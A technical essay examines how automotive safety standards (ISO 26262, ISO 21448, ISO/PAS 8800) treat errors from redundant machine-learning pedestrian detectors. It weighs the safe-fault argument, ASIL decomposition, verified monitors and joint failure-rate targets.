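
Morikawa and Matsubara also concede that the original ASIL may still apply to every channel. If the goal of braking for pedestrians has ASIL C, developers may have to build all three ML components to ASIL C. ASIL decomposition, a separate provision of the standard, can lower the level for redundant elements, but the safe-fault argument by itself does not.

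This is a problem for the whole concept because developers would need an accepted way to build an ML component to a given ASIL. The paper's explainable development process is supposed to provide one, but the paper describes it as hard to reconcile fully with current standards. If developers had such a process, one component might be enough for some systems, but without it they face the same problem with each of the three components.

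The authors compared the cost and difficulty of their five concepts with rough scores from 0 (none) to 3 (significant or difficult). A lower total is better:

| Concept | New development | Hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Redundancy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Explainable development | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Quantitative evaluation | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
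| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Redundancy ranks last by a wide margin. It scores worst on new development and hardware because it needs at least three sufficiently independent components, and worst on difficulty because those components must have different designs. After retraining, developers have to test the component and then its integration into the system, whereas the monitoring concept requires only the integration test.

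The totals should not carry much weight, because they count four rough judgements equally and leave out how much each concept reduces the risk of a crash. An expensive concept could still be the right choice for a car without an attentive driver. The paper does not follow the totals strictly either. It calls monitoring the most applicable concept in practical development, but regards explainable development and quantitative evaluation as the attractive ways to reduce costs, and concludes that combining those two can partly solve the technical problems. Proven in use has one of the two lowest totals, but the paper considers the long period of use and strict conditions it requires a crucial disadvantage.

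Morikawa has continued to work on the safety of AI systems. *人とAIが共存する未来社会の安全安心を支える技術* (Morikawa, 2026), a set of slides for a business event, presents SEAMS alongside HMCES, a newer project on technology for a society in which people and AI develop together. He is now an executive officer at Witz and belongs to a working group in SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission that writes AI standards.

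## The case against: a wrong output is not a random hardware fault

Morikawa and Matsubara's argument depends on a rule that ISO wrote for hardware. A critic can accept everything they say about diverse channels and still reject the safe-fault classification, because a network that misses a pedestrian has not broken down. If the critic is right, engineers can't use that classification to skip analyzing three simultaneous misses, however rare they are.

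### Definitions written for hardware

The objection rests on the definition of a multiple-point failure, which requires several independent hardware faults. When three detectors with working hardware miss the same pedestrian, there are no hardware faults to count, so the failure cannot be classed as single-point or multiple-point in this sense. The standard's diagram for classifying faults also covers only hardware elements.

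Defenders of the proposal can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a safe fault need only be a "fault". Under that definition alone, engineers still have to show that a miss does not significantly raise the probability of violating the safety goal. They can count faults instead only under the note on faults of order three or higher, and that note depends on the narrower term.

The open reading also has the odd result that ML errors could count as safe faults but not as any of the dangerous kinds. Suppose a car has a single pedestrian detector and fails to brake whenever the detector misses someone. A hardware fault with this effect would be a single-point fault. The miss could not be one, because single-point faults are hardware faults, and for the same reason it could not be a residual or dual-point fault. Defenders could avoid this result by ignoring the word "hardware" in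 all the definitions, but in 2018 ISO added the word to the definition of a dual-point failure.

### The same mistake in every car

The restriction to hardware makes sense because random hardware faults are rare, independent and scattered over time. A cracked resistor in one car does not make a resistor crack in the next. Three such faults hardly ever coincide, so counting faults works as a shortcut.

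A trained network's parameters normally stay fixed once the car is on the road. The network therefore makes the same mistake each time it receives the same image, and every car with that version of the software has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a man in a reflective coat waiting at a crossing, all in the same hour. If each car's radar has a failure rate of 100 FIT, the chance that at least one radar fails in that hour is one in ten thousand. But if the camera network can't recognise people in reflective coats, nearly all 1,000 cameras may fail to detect him.

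A wrong output from a neural network looks like a systematic failure, since only a design change, such as retraining, removes the weakness that causes it. Three copies of one network would all share that weakness, but Morikawa and Matsubara require three different designs.

They could also reply that no two camera images on a real road are identical. Light, distance and posture vary between pedestrians, so a network's misses look random. Developers can estimate a miss rate from tests, much as hardware engineers estimate a failure rate.

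However, the estimate depends on the roads in the test as well as the network. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians in summer might miss 5% in winter, even though the network hasn't changed. Heat also changes a resistor's failure rate, but engineers know roughly by how much. Nobody has a similar curve for how reflective coats change a network's miss rate.

Three hardware channels fail together only if a separate fault arises in each, whereas three ML channels already have their weaknesses when the car leaves the factory. The ML channels can fail together whenever the car meets a pedestrian whom all three networks handle badly, so the number of channels means little until engineers know how far the weaknesses overlap.

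### How ISO 21448 divides the ground

The introduction to the companion standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives examples of functional insufficiencies, including a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly. ISO adds that these insufficiencies are particularly relevant to machine learning.

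A table in the introduction matches the causes of hazardous events to standards. It assigns faults in electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262. The row for functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms lists only ISO 21448, although other rows, including those for foreseeable misuse and the vehicle's surroundings, list both standards.

ISO 21448 also excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. Read literally, this means that if a missed pedestrian were a fault under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 would not apply to it. If it were also a safe fault, ISO 26262 would require engineers to do little about it. Neither standard would then require much work on a pedestrian detector's most obvious dangerous error, which ISO is very unlikely to have intended.

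In the same introduction, ISO writes that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. This partly supports the proposal, because a gap in the training data could then count as a fault. But a systematic fault is not a random hardware fault, so this interpretation also counts against classing the gap as a safe fault. ISO 26262 credits redundancy against systematic faults separately, through ASIL decomposition.

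ISO also qualifies the concession. The measures against insufficiencies are specific to ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. ISO (2022) describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. A miss within the 7% that SMIRK's specification allows is arguably part of that behaviour rather than a deviation from it.

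When Morikawa and Matsubara wrote in August 2020, only the preliminary 2019 version of ISO 21448 existed, and ISO had not yet extended the standard's scope to all levels of driving automation. They had more reason to try to fit ML errors into ISO 26262 than they would now.

### Insufficiencies that do harm only together

ISO 21448 has its own terms for redundancy. In its model, a specific feature of a driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates a functional insufficiency in an element. The element then produces an "output insufficiency", which leads to hazardous vehicle behaviour alone or together with other output insufficiencies.

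For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat at night could be the triggering condition. The camera network's low accuracy in the dark is the functional insufficiency, and its failure to detect the pedestrian is the output insufficiency. A car that brakes whenever any one channel detects a pedestrian will fail to brake only if its radar and lidar channels also miss the pedestrian.

Clause 3 defines a single-point functional insufficiency as one that leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point functional insufficiency as one that leads to it only when combined with insufficiencies of other elements. Which term applies depends on the architecture. The same camera network has a single-point insufficiency in SMIRK, where a miss by the camera alone prevents braking, and a multiple-point insufficiency in the three-channel car.

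The terms closely resemble those of ISO 26262, but clause 3 does not exempt insufficiencies based on how many must combine. A multiple-point insufficiency may need one other insufficiency or five, and the clause defines no class of safe insufficiencies. This omission is weaker evidence than a prohibition would be, but ISO carried over the distinction between single and multiple points without the exemption that goes with it in ISO 26262.

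ISO 21448 also omits the word "independent" here, whereas ISO 26262 requires the faults in a multiple-point failure to be independent. ISO 21448 allows "one or more triggering conditions" to activate the insufficiencies, so a single dark coat can be enough for all three channels. This suits ML components better because it does not assume that their errors have separate causes.

In an example from ISO, a motorway assistant steers while the driver is supposed to watch the road, and a camera monitors the driver's attention. Harm can occur only if the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition makes the system steer wrongly, and another prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. ISO still uses this case to explain how harm can occur, even though all three must coincide. Engineers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable against a criterion such as a maximum number of incidents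 per hour.

### When redundancy is the safety concept

Even if the scope objection fails and the safe-fault class does include ML errors, the exception for faults that are relevant in the safety concept is still a problem for the proposal. Redundancy is one of Morikawa and Matsubara's five "safety concepts". They use the phrase more loosely than ISO does, but a developer who followed their advice would write the three channels into the technical safety concept. The developer would then find it hard to argue that a failure of all three is irrelevant to that concept.

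The exception leaves few cases where the proposal could apply. Suppose the car may miss no more than one pedestrian in 100,000, and each channel independently misses one in 100. Two channels would both miss one in 10,000, which is too many. Three would all miss one in a million, which meets the target. But the design then needs the third channel, so a miss by all three is relevant and can't be treated as a safe fault.

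If each channel missed only one pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses were independent, two channels would both miss one in 100 million. The third channel would be a spare, and the permission could apply. But to know this, the engineers would already have had to estimate how often two channels are wrong together, which is most of the work the permission was supposed to save.

A second pedestrian detector is there to control the effect of a miss by the first, which counts against defenders who reply that it is not a safety mechanism. Defenders could also point out that the faults count as safe by default, "unless" someone shows that they are relevant. But the developer's own design documents would show that the faults are relevant if those documents relied on all three channels to meet the safety goal.

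Without permission to treat the combination of three faults as safe, engineers can still use the design, but they have to include that combination in their analysis. This is easy for a hardware engineer, because the three failure rates are known and their product is tiny. An ML developer has no such rates and has to measure how often the channels are wrong together. The objection therefore removes the main benefit of the safe-fault class for ML components, which is avoiding that measurement.

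The second objection is harder to resolve. ISO could resolve the first by deleting the word "hardware" from a few definitions, but the safety of a design that needs three channels would still depend on how often all three fail.

### AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in cars and keeps the same division. Engineers adapt or extend ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. A draft from August 2024 listed Parts 4 (systems), 6 (software) and 8 (supporting processes) of ISO 26262 for adaptation, but not Part 5 (hardware). The published version refers more generally to "relevant clauses", so it no longer specifically leaves out Part 5.

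ISO lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements separately in the document's scope. Any of the three could cause a network to miss the same pedestrian. The network may be poor at recognising dark coats, which is an insufficiency. A programmer may have made a mistake when converting the network for the car's processor, which is a systematic error. Or a failing memory cell may have changed one of the network's internal numbers, which is a random hardware error.

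The scope objection does not apply to a fault in the memory cell. If that fault could cause harm only in combination with independent hardware faults in the radar and lidar channels, engineers could class it as safe in the usual way, even though it is in an ML component.

Counting only hardware faults can understate the risk. Once a memory fault has disabled the camera channel, the car will fail to brake if the radar and lidar channels both miss a pedestrian, even with no further hardware fault. If each channel independently misses one pedestrian in a hundred, losing the camera raises the chance of missing a given pedestrian from one in a million to one in ten thousand. ISO 26262 defines a safe fault as one that does not significantly increase the probability of violating a safety goal, and a hundredfold increase is hard to call insignificant. A hardware fault of order three may therefore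 fail that definition in a car with ML channels.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats redundancy as one measure among many. It lists architectural measures in an annex that contains only guidance, and it adapts redundancy patterns from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to make the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers instead have to build an argument for each project, so a general rule that three channels are enough would not fit in the document.

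ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology, which gives defenders some support. This might include a very small model whose outputs engineers can check completely, but a camera-based pedestrian detector is a much harder case.

### Three kinds of sensor under the newer standards

Engineers can leave a gap between these standards when they assume that a classification under one also holds under another. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe such a case in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They argue that ISO 26262 was not designed to address the performance limits of AI components.

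One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. An AI perception module determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the car may offer the feature where it cannot steer safely.

Abbaspour and colleagues rated this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, so under ISO 26262 the hazard gets the QM label and no ASIL. It still needs an assessment of residual risk under ISO 21448, because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Some engineers nevertheless take the QM label to mean that the component is harmless. The label "safe fault" could cause the same misunderstanding. An engineer who applies it to a missed pedestrian may consider the matter closed, although the duties under ISO 21448 remain.

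Abbaspour and colleagues propose a remedy close to Morikawa and Matsubara's redundancy concept, in which the module has to combine at least three independent kinds of sensing (GPS, camera and radar). They also set performance limits for the module and propose comparing the risk measured in tests with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. However, they give no credit simply for using three kinds of sensing.

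One of these limits allows the combined module one false classification in ten hours of operation. As a hardware failure rate, that would be 100 million FIT, or ten million times the ASIL D limit. The comparison is rough, because most false classifications may do no harm. At 100 kilometres per hour, the limit amounts to one false classification per 1,000 kilometres, so the module would meet the target only if no more than one in a thousand false classifications led to an undesired event. The figures illustrate the method and do not come from product tests, but they show how far the allowed rate of false classifications can exceed the limit for hardware failures, even for a module with three kinds of sensor.

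### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO could settle the textual question in the third edition of ISO 26262, now in preparation. Comments on a working draft of the new vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO. Part 5, which covers hardware, has since moved further. National standards bodies began voting on its draft, and on the draft of Part 8, on 14 October 2026. Such votes normally last twelve weeks, so these should close in early January 2027.

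This is faster than some in the industry expected. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a consultancy's overview from July, put this stage in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had predicted publication in 2027.

The scope of ISO 26262 has not moved towards Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal. The working draft of the vocabulary still deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The summary of the working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production and operation, still excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems. There is no sign of a change to the safe-fault note, though one remains possible because ISO's public summaries do not discuss individual fault classes.

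The new edition is more likely to address ML in Part 6, which covers software. UL expected ISO to adapt Part 6 to machine learning, add guidance on training data, and align the edition with ISO/PAS 8800. By July 2026, Part 6 had received about 300 comments, more than any other part, and Omnex still listed ML validation among the gaps for the committees to close. Treating a network as software would support the view that its mistakes are systematic.

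ISO is also turning its guidance on AI into a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary. The scope of Part 1 refers to "AI errors", whereas ISO/PAS 8800 lists insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. If ISO ever defines a class of AI errors that engineers may disregard, it will more likely do so in this series than in the hardware part of ISO 26262.

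## The case for ASIL decomposition or a separate monitor

ISO 26262 allows credit for redundant software through ASIL decomposition, without classifying anything as a safe fault. Engineers who prefer this approach accept that a network's mistakes are more like design errors than random hardware faults. They keep those mistakes in the analysis and seek to develop each channel to a lower ASIL because another channel can meet the same requirement.

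ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) has one clause on decomposition and another on the dependent failures that can invalidate it. A 2026 working draft of the next edition keeps both topics in its scope.

### Splitting one requirement into two

Decomposition works in five steps:

1. Engineers take a safety requirement and its ASIL.
2. They replace it with two redundant requirements, each sufficient on its own to achieve the safety goal.
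3. They assign these to two sufficiently independent elements.
4. They lower the ASIL of each requirement according to a list of permitted splits.
5. They check the independence. If it is insufficient, both requirements go back to the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

An ASIL D requirement has three permitted splits:

- C(D) + A(D)
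- B(D) + B(D)
- D(D) + QM(D)

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal, kept in the label because some duties, such as testing the two elements together, remain at that level. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts of a split always add up to the original. Engineers can also split a requirement more than once, so three channels could share an ASIL D requirement as B(D), A(D) and A(D). This would ease Morikawa and Matsubara's worry that every channel might keep the original ASIL.

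*Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (Automotive SPIN, 2011) calls decomposition a qualitative concept that mainly addresses systematic problems. It is not a calculation of reliability, although the sum makes it look like one. *ASIL Decomposition* (D'Ambrosio and Debouk, 2013) states that decomposition is not intended to lower the ASIL of hardware for random failures. If two ASIL B(D) channels share an ASIL D braking goal, the hardware must still meet the ASIL D targets, including the limit of 10 FIT. The calculated FIT value already reflects the redundancy, so relaxing the limit as well would count the second channel twice.

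Two identical copies of a program or network do not normally qualify, because they share the systematic failures that decomposition is meant to address.

D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing the standard, found that companies did not always apply decomposition as intended. One possible reason was that designers worked from the bottom up, combining components that already had an ASIL to reach a higher one. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) comes close to this approach when it gives the split of ASIL D into two ASIL B components as an example of building a reliable system from less reliable parts. To claim ASIL D for a system of two ASIL B networks, engineers have to start from the requirement and show that either network can meet it alone, rather than just add the ratings together.

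ASIL decomposition fits ML errors better than the safe-fault class does, because it was designed for systematic failures. But Part 9 excludes nominal performance, so the scope objection still partly applies. The duties under ISO 21448 would remain even if the decomposition were valid.

### What the channels share

The check in the fifth step is called dependent failure analysis. Engineers list everything that connects the two elements and ask whether a fault or event there could make both fail. If it could, they remove the connection or control its effects. An annex to Part 9 gives a framework for finding such connections.

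The analysis covers both cascading and common cause failures. *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of online engineering notes, lists freedom from interference among the independence requirements. That requirement is narrower and means only that neither element can corrupt the other. Two networks on separate computers can meet it completely and still miss the same pedestrian.

For ML channels, the analysis would have to examine at least the following:

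| Shared item | How both channels could miss the same pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both networks learned from images that contain no wheelchairs |
| Labels | One labelling firm left out people half hidden by parked cars |
| Pretrained model | Both teams started from a public network that responds weakly to dark clothing |
| Tools | One conversion program rounded the internal numbers of both networks too coarsely |
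| Sensors | Dirt on one camera spoils the input to both networks |
| Compute | An overloaded chip delays both networks |

Supplier lists and design documents would reveal most of these connections, but not a gap that two teams created separately. If neither team thought to collect images of wheelchairs, both networks may miss wheelchairs even though the teams shared nothing. Separately trained networks can make correlated errors, so a list of shared items is not enough to establish independence.

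Standard practice may also need extending to cover such gaps. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems*, the advance notice for the 2019 paper on decomposition, announces ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings covered by ISO 21448. It considers the whole chain from sensors through perception algorithms to chips.

### Several encoders in one network

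Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, claim to build this kind of redundancy into a single network. A transformer is a neural network that learns how strongly each part of its input should influence the others. In their concept, each type of sensor has its own encoder, which turns the sensor's data into numbers that the transformer combines. If one sensor fails, the others still supply information. Kirchner and colleagues write that the independence of the encoders "structurally parallels" ISO 26262's requirement for freedom from common cause failures.

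The implementation they describe does not support the parallel. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps and aligns the result with the image. One shared component then cuts the combined data into pieces for the transformer. The only separate encoder in this description handles text, such as the driver's navigation requests. An alignment error could therefore corrupt the combined data, and a fault in the shared component could affect everything after it.

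Separate encoders would not be enough for decomposition either, because each element has to meet the safety requirement by itself. An encoder produces internal numbers, not a decision to brake, and both encoders depend on the same transformer to interpret them. The transformer learns how to weigh its inputs, so engineers cannot inspect it as they could a voting rule, although Kirchner and colleagues compare its merging of the data to a voter.

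The design may still handle a broken camera better than a camera-only network would. The paper reports no experiments, though, and leaves verifying independence to future work. Under the rule for insufficiently independent elements, the whole network would keep the original ASIL.

### Braking with two ML channels

Suppose a car without an attentive driver must brake for any pedestrian in its path. Its engineers rate a missed pedestrian S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. They split the requirement between a camera network and a lidar network, each at ASIL B(D), with separate computers and power supplies. The car brakes if either network detects a pedestrian. The small program that combines the two outputs has no backup, so it stays at ASIL D.

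*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes a similar design for freight trains. The voter reports an obstacle as soon as either of two channels does, and uses the shorter distance if the channels differ. The paper concludes that a single ML channel could not achieve the hazard rates required for the train's safety level. In cars, the chip and software supplier Mobileye has been developing one channel with cameras and another with radar and lidar, according to Electronics360, a trade publication.

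The braking split works only for missed pedestrians. Either network can trigger the brakes, so the two are not redundant for the goal of preventing unnecessary braking. If that goal is rated ASIL C, each network must meet ASIL C for false alarms, which removes much of the benefit of the split. Requiring both networks to agree before the car brakes would allow a split for false alarms, but each network would then need to meet the full ASIL D for misses.

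ASIL decomposition also does not set a limit on how often either network may be wrong. Two networks that each miss one pedestrian in a hundred get the same ASILs as two that each miss one in a million.

### Braking with a monitor

The engineers could instead use the split D(D) + QM(D). The ML channel handles normal driving at QM, the ordinary quality level. A separate monitor without ML must meet the whole ASIL D requirement. It brakes hard if lidar shows any solid object in the car's path and the car is about to lose its chance to avoid it.

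At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. The ML channel might start slowing gently 40 metres before a pedestrian. If it doesn't, the monitor has to act before the distance falls below 16 metres.

The monitor can detect obstacles in general instead of recognising pedestrians. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* explains that engineers can write a complete specification for detecting obstacles but not for detecting pedestrians. The obstacle requirement is stricter, because detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian. It is insufficient only where the car must know what an object is, for example if it cannot avoid hitting one of two objects.

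The ML channel could still brake without cause. Engineers could limit it to gentle braking and develop the limiter to the ASIL of the false-alarm goal. They also have to keep the QM parts from disturbing the monitor. Abbaspour and colleagues note that many parts supporting ML perception, such as image pre-processing units and data pipelines, have only a QM rating. If the monitor received its lidar data through one of these parts, a fault in that part could disable both the monitor and the ML channel.

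A monitor that checks only the network's outputs would be a weaker choice. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested one alongside a pedestrian detector in a simulator. It required the detector to recognise a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the monitor caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures. It gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

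In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule, but it compares the label with the ground truth, which is not available to a monitor in a real car. The monitor also flagged cases where a tracked pedestrian suddenly vanished, but it would have had nothing to track if the detector had missed the pedestrian from the start. The monitor is therefore a useful safety mechanism, but it cannot meet the braking requirement alone.

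### Can a network meet ASIL B?

The design with two ML channels works only if developers can build a network to ASIL B. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked which software development methods in the standard's first edition make sense for ML components. They found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply. For example, a rule against reusing variable names is meaningless for a trained network. Other techniques, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, applied without change.

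*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 follow-up by two of the same researchers, measured how two problems limit the recommended verification and testing methods. Without a complete specification, about half of the methods remained usable, even if people could understand how the component worked. People usually cannot understand a neural network's internal workings. Without that understanding, but with a specification, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspecting the design. A network that detects pedestrians has both problems.

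These shares barely differed between ASILs. Lowering a network from ASIL D to ASIL B therefore reduces the number of methods developers must apply but barely changes the proportion that doesn't work for ML. Salay and colleagues recommended partial specifications, requirements for the training data, and diverse redundant networks, rather than avoiding ML altogether. The 2018 report added that developers should use ordinary programming wherever they can specify the task completely.

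Much of this is now in official guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to parts without AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a component that estimates a battery's charge, places a conventional pre-processing program under ISO 26262 even if it is part of the AI system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 still requires evidence for each conventional software component, including a specification and tests.

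Critics can therefore no longer dismiss developers by arguing that the rules ignore ML. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that existing standards do not provide this translation for cars that let the driver look away until asked to take over. An ASIL B label does not provide it either, because it specifies no permitted miss rate. The monitor design avoids much of this difficulty by leaving the network at QM.

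### A verified safety layer

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind. It builds on Simplex, an older design in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something unsafe. An earlier version for perception, Perception Simplex, detects obstacles with a conventional lidar program, and its safety layer stops the car if the ML system misses one.

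The lidar program comes with a mathematical guarantee. It detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be. For example, if *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the program would be sure to detect a child 1.1 metres tall at up to 50 metres, but a person lying on the road with a height of 0.3 metres only at up to 10 metres. With the braking figures above, the car would have to drive no faster than about 38 kilometres per hour to be sure of stopping for that person.

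The earlier version often stops for obstacles beside the car's lane because it can't locate the lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use lane markings detected by the ML system. The safety layer then brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's lane and releases the throttle for those in the next one. It can also report an obstacle to the ML system, which can then plan a new route instead of stopping.

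Using ML information in the safety layer could undermine the guarantee, so Bansal and colleagues set an independence condition. They draw the software as a graph, with arrows showing how faults can spread. The safety layer may use an ML function only if no path of arrows connects that function and the ML obstacle detector in either direction. They prove that, under this condition, a fault in the obstacle detector alone cannot cause unsafe behaviour.

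If lane detection also fails, the guarantee no longer applies. If every fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each arrow and both functions are faulty, the chance of unsafe behaviour is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with the earlier version of the layer and 62.5% with the version that uses lane markings.

This independence condition is weaker than the one in ISO 26262 because it rules out a fault spreading from one function to the other, but not a common cause that affects both. In the tests, one end-to-end network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in a shared early stage could corrupt both outputs even though neither output feeds into the other. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues prohibit the safety layer from using such a stage directly, but the lane markings can still carry the fault into the safety layer.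 Their proof avoids the problem by assuming that lane detection is correct.

Each design was run ten times in simulation, with the ML system made to ignore an obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the ML system alone crashed every time, while the designs with either safety layer never crashed. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but the earlier version of the safety layer completed only 10% of its runs because it kept stopping, compared with 70% for the version that used lane markings. In a separate simulator, where the ML system could plan a new route, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

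The tests took place in clear daylight without traffic, and the guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It also holds for obstacles moving away, which covers many motorway situations. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, which is the main case for the braking function.

### How much a simple monitor must see

Critics of the monitor can argue from these results that a program simple enough to verify may not detect enough to keep people safe. A lidar program that measures shapes cannot use a pedestrian's posture to predict that she is about to step off the kerb. If engineers make it more cautious, it will brake for drifting steam or a plastic bag and violate the goal of not braking without cause. Making it more selective may require the learned perception they were trying to avoid.

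Defenders can reply that the monitor only has to prevent a collision under stated conditions, not drive the car, and that engineers can restrict those conditions. A shuttle that travels at 15 kilometres per hour on a closed road needs only about 2.3 metres to stop with the braking figures above. Its monitor doesn't need to predict what a pedestrian will do until she is quite close, and an unnecessary stop at that speed is unlikely to injure anyone.

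The reply is convincing for the shuttle, but much less so for a car in city traffic at 50 kilometres per hour. There, the monitor either stops the car too often or has to use ML, as it did with the lane markings. If it uses ML, engineers again have to find out how often the ML functions are wrong and whether they are wrong at the same time.

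## The case for judging the joint failure rate directly

The safe-fault argument, the objection to it and ASIL decomposition all depend on how often the channels are wrong at the same time, which is unknown. The fourth view holds that redundant pedestrian detectors deserve as much credit as this joint failure rate justifies, so developers should estimate the rate and compare it with a target. On this view, the number of channels, their ASILs and their diversity matter only if they lower the rate.

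This view allows shortcuts that set a numerical limit on failure rates. Gleirscher and colleagues also studied a three-module version of their train obstacle detector. EN 50129, a railway electronics standard, does not require engineers to detect triple faults if each module fails rarely enough. The modules qualified because each failed less than 2×10⁻⁴ times per hour, but the team still calculated a hazard rate for the combined system. The ISO 26262 shortcut for triple faults has no such threshold. If a car encounters one pedestrian an hour and one of its channels misses one in a hundred, that channel fails at 50 times the railway threshold.

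### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

For this comparison, developers can use the acceptance criterion and the validation target from ISO 21448. The acceptance criterion expresses how much risk is tolerable. The validation target is a value that the tests must reach to support the claim that the system meets the criterion. For example, the criterion might be at most one injury in 10 million hours of driving, and the validation target 30 million test hours without an injury.

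The standard prescribes no figure for either, so developers have to choose and defend their own. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) describe the question of how safe is safe enough as still unsettled.

Proposed targets differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the accident rate of an average German driver at about 10⁻⁵ per hour and treat it as the minimum standard. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a target fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A developer who claims to meet the target therefore has to say which event the target covers.

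A figure for the whole car must then be converted into a figure for the perception system. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, existing standards do not provide this conversion. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works through an example from aviation, in which an ML component looks for a certain kind of sign while an aircraft taxis. A fault tree for the whole system limits the component's probability of missing the sign to less than 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The paper then relates this limit to the probability of a miss in a single image.

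### A formula for machinery sensors

Morikawa and Matsubara's quantitative evaluation concept uses a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, *Safety of machinery* (2019), a specification for sensors that protect people from machines.

Suppose situations that need a correct output arise D times an hour, and the component gives a safe output each time with probability P. Dangerous failures then occur D × (1 − P) times an hour. If the limit is L dangerous failures an hour, then

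D × (1 − P) < L, and therefore P > 1 − L/D

Morikawa and Matsubara give the example of SIL 3, the second-strictest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, for which P must exceed 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁸. They do not state the demand rate D behind this figure, but it is easy to recover. SIL 3 covers rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. With the upper end as L:

D = 10⁻⁷ / (2.5×10⁻⁸) = 4 per hour

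The example therefore assumes one demand every 15 minutes. At the same demand rate, the next less strict class allows ten times as many failures per demand, which is consistent with SIL 2, and the next stricter class allows a tenth as many, which is consistent with SIL 4.

A rate of four demands an hour may suit a machine that people often approach, but a car rarely needs emergency braking. If a car needs it once in 1,000 hours, the same limit L allows one miss in 10,000 demands, compared with one in 40 million in the machinery example. Developers who copied the machinery figure would set a requirement 4,000 times too strict. They could also set one that is too lenient by counting only dramatic emergencies and leaving out ordinary encounters in which a miss would be just as dangerous.

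Morikawa and Matsubara apply the formula to a single component that measures distance, and assume that its errors follow a normal distribution. To reach a probability of 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁸, the range of harmless errors would have to extend about 5.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the standard deviation is half a metre, the car must tolerate errors of up to about 2.8 metres. Tests provide almost no data that far from the mean. A normal distribution around the true distance also does not describe the error when a network overlooks a pedestrian completely, because the network then gives no distance.

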